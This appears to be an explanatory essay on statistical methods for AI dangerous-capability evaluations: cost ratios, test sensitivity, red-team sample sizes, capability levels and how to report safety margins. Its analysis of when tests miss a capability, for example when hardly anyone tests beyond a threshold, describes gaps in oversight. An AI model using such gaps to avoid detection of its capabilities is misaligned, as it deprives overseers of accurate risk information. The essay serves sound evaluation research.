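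Expert panels can supply some of the missing figures. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. When these experts estimated how AI would change one type of ransomware attack, they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about chances of success. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI. A language model simulating experts gave estimates of quantities up to 70% lower than the human ones. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

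The cybersecurity experts on a panel like this know more than most people about how much damage an attack would do, but they have no special authority on how much delay the public should accept to avoid it.

Legislators do have that authority, but their rules leave much undecided. SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than USD 1 billion in damage. If the two conditions are equally serious, each casualty counts as much as USD 20 million in damage, though legislators may not have had that exchange rate in mind. The definition also specifies the size of the harm but not an acceptable probability of it. Anterola and colleagues note that SB-53 penalises developers only for breaking their own safety frameworks, so the developer still largely chooses the ratio.

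Researchers who can't settle on a cost sometimes report results for many. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order. It evaluates each policy at seven cost ratios between 0.1 and 9, which correspond to probability thresholds from 91% down to 10%. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a model of when to release an AI system, varies the cost of delay because outsiders can't observe it. In that model, the length of the delay involves a trade-off only within a band of costs, so a developer whose costs lie clearly outside the band doesn't need to know them exactly.

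### How testing effort affects the chance of a miss

Even a well-chosen cost ratio helps little if the tests rarely detect the capability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models detection using a single scale of danger. Its estimator reports the highest level at which any test detects a danger. The paper assumes tests never raise a false alarm, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

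The *test sensitivity* r(u) measures how intensively the evaluators test at level u. If a system's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y* to y.

Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level can show that the system has crossed the threshold, because it fails any harder test, and passing a test below the threshold doesn't show that it has crossed. Bova and colleagues compare strong testing with testing a quarter as intensive. Their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. The table shows the chance of a miss for a system at level 10, the top of the scale.

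| Testing and threshold | Strong testing | Weak testing |
|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level, threshold at 5 | under 0.01% | 8% |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, threshold at 5 | 9% | 41% |
| Same drop, threshold at 8 | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, strong testing at lower levels is useless because hardly anyone tests beyond the threshold. A developer might get into this position by testing carefully for today's dangers while its models improve quickly. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. They expect competition to make the problem worse, since companies in a race have less time to build tests for the next level.

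How much a clean result lowers the probability of danger depends on the chance of a miss. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being at level 10 and is otherwise below the threshold, and the tests find nothing. In the second row, the probability of danger falls to about 2% with strong testing and 9% with weak testing. In the third row, it is still 17%. A developer whose ratio is 19 to 1 should use safeguards when the probability is above 5%, so a clean result would justify releasing the system without them only after the strong testing in the second row.

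These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to work out the sensitivity of two real sets of evaluations. A single scale is also a strong assumption, because a model may be dangerous in one respect and harmless in another.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many harmless answers it takes to support a claim of safety. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, with both rates equally likely beforehand, and releasing it at the higher rate is 100 times as bad as delaying it unnecessarily. The evaluator then needs about 915 harmless answers in a row. If releasing it at the higher rate were only 10 times as bad, about 458 would be enough, because the number grows with the logarithm of this ratio. The number depends much more strongly on the rate of harm. If the two possible rates were 1 in 100,000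 and 1 in 200,000, a ratio of 100 to 1 would require about 920,000 harmless answers.

Better tests can help more than longer ones. If a red team could get harmful answers from 90% of high-risk systems but only 10% of low-risk ones, three independent failed attempts would be stronger evidence of low risk than the 915 prompts.

Choosing the number of attempts can also involve an unstated judgement about costs. Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards as soon as a model's success rate on the simulated network attack is statistically distinguishable from zero. They don't want the rule to depend on one noisy result, but with their confidence interval, a single success always triggers it. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not triggering the rule in ten attempts, and an 8% chance in 50. Whoever sets the number of attempts therefore decides how often the rule misses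 such a model.

### A capability level at 10% success

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes another way to turn test results into a number that people can act on. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, plots a system's success rate against task difficulty. The capability level is the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a preset value, such as 10%.

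A low success rate makes sense when an attacker can easily try many times. With a 10% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. A company that wants to delegate work but has to check every result would prefer a much higher rate. The choice of rate greatly changes the measured horizon. On METR's curve, a system with a 50% horizon of 4 hours has a 10% horizon of 36 hours if the slope β is 1, and about 156 hours if β is 0.6.

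This choice reflects what kind of success matters, but it doesn't protect against errors in the estimate. If an evaluator makes only ten attempts at the difficulty where the true success rate is 10%, there is a 35% chance of seeing no success at all, and the reported level could then be too low. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, which is optimistic because systems tend to succeed or fail consistently on the same task. An evaluator who fears underestimates still needs a margin on top of the 10% level.

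Irregular measures the capability level separately from *threat modelling*, which determines what level is worrying for a given kind of attack. People who worry about different attacks can then use the same measurement.

### Keeping the margin out of the estimate

People who use the same estimate often face different losses from errors, so they need different quantiles. Suppose again that an evaluator's best guess for a time horizon is 4 hours, with a standard deviation of one doubling. A safety team that considers underestimates five times as bad as overestimates needs 7.8 hours. A company that wants to delegate work and considers overestimates five times as bad needs about 2 hours. A forecaster may want the median, 4 hours. If the evaluator publishes only 7.8 hours, the company and the forecaster can't work out the figures they need without knowing how large a margin was added.

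Hidden margins can also add up. If the safety team mistakes 7.8 hours for a best guess, it will add its own margin and plan for 15.3 hours. That figure would be right if underestimates were about 37 times as bad as overestimates, rather than five times.

Reporting only cautious estimates also distorts trends. Suppose an evaluator's best guess for one system is 4 hours, with an uncertainty of two doublings, and the cautious estimate is 15.3 hours. For the next system, the best guess is 8 hours, better tests have halved the uncertainty to one doubling, and the cautious estimate is 15.6 hours. Someone who sees only the cautious estimates would think that progress had almost stopped, although the best guess doubled. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) lists better quantitative risk assessment as a research priority, partly because it would reduce the need for large safety margins.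 Users can see this reduction only if evaluators report the margin separately.

The margin a user should add to an estimate depends on both the tests and the user's losses. With a constant sensitivity of k, Bova and colleagues' estimator falls short of the truth by about 1/k on average. A user with losses of 5 to 1 should add ln(6)/k, which is 0.9 levels for strong testing and 3.6 for weak testing. A user with equal losses should add only ln(2)/k, which is 0.3 levels for strong testing and 1.4 for weak testing. The evaluator is in the best position to estimate k, but users know their own losses.

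The case for publishing a cautious number rather than a best guess is that many readers will see only one figure and treat it as exact. If the main use of an estimate is to trigger safeguards, a best guess will mislead most of the people who rely on it. A developer that applies its own safety margin can also choose one that suits its business, while the outsiders whom an underestimate would harm have no say in that choice.

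This is a good argument against leaving the margin to the developer, but it doesn't require the evaluator to withhold its best guess. An evaluator can publish the median together with a cautious figure, and state the cost ratio for which that figure is right. A regulator or a safety framework could set this ratio before the tests begin, so the developer can't reduce the margin after seeing an inconvenient result.
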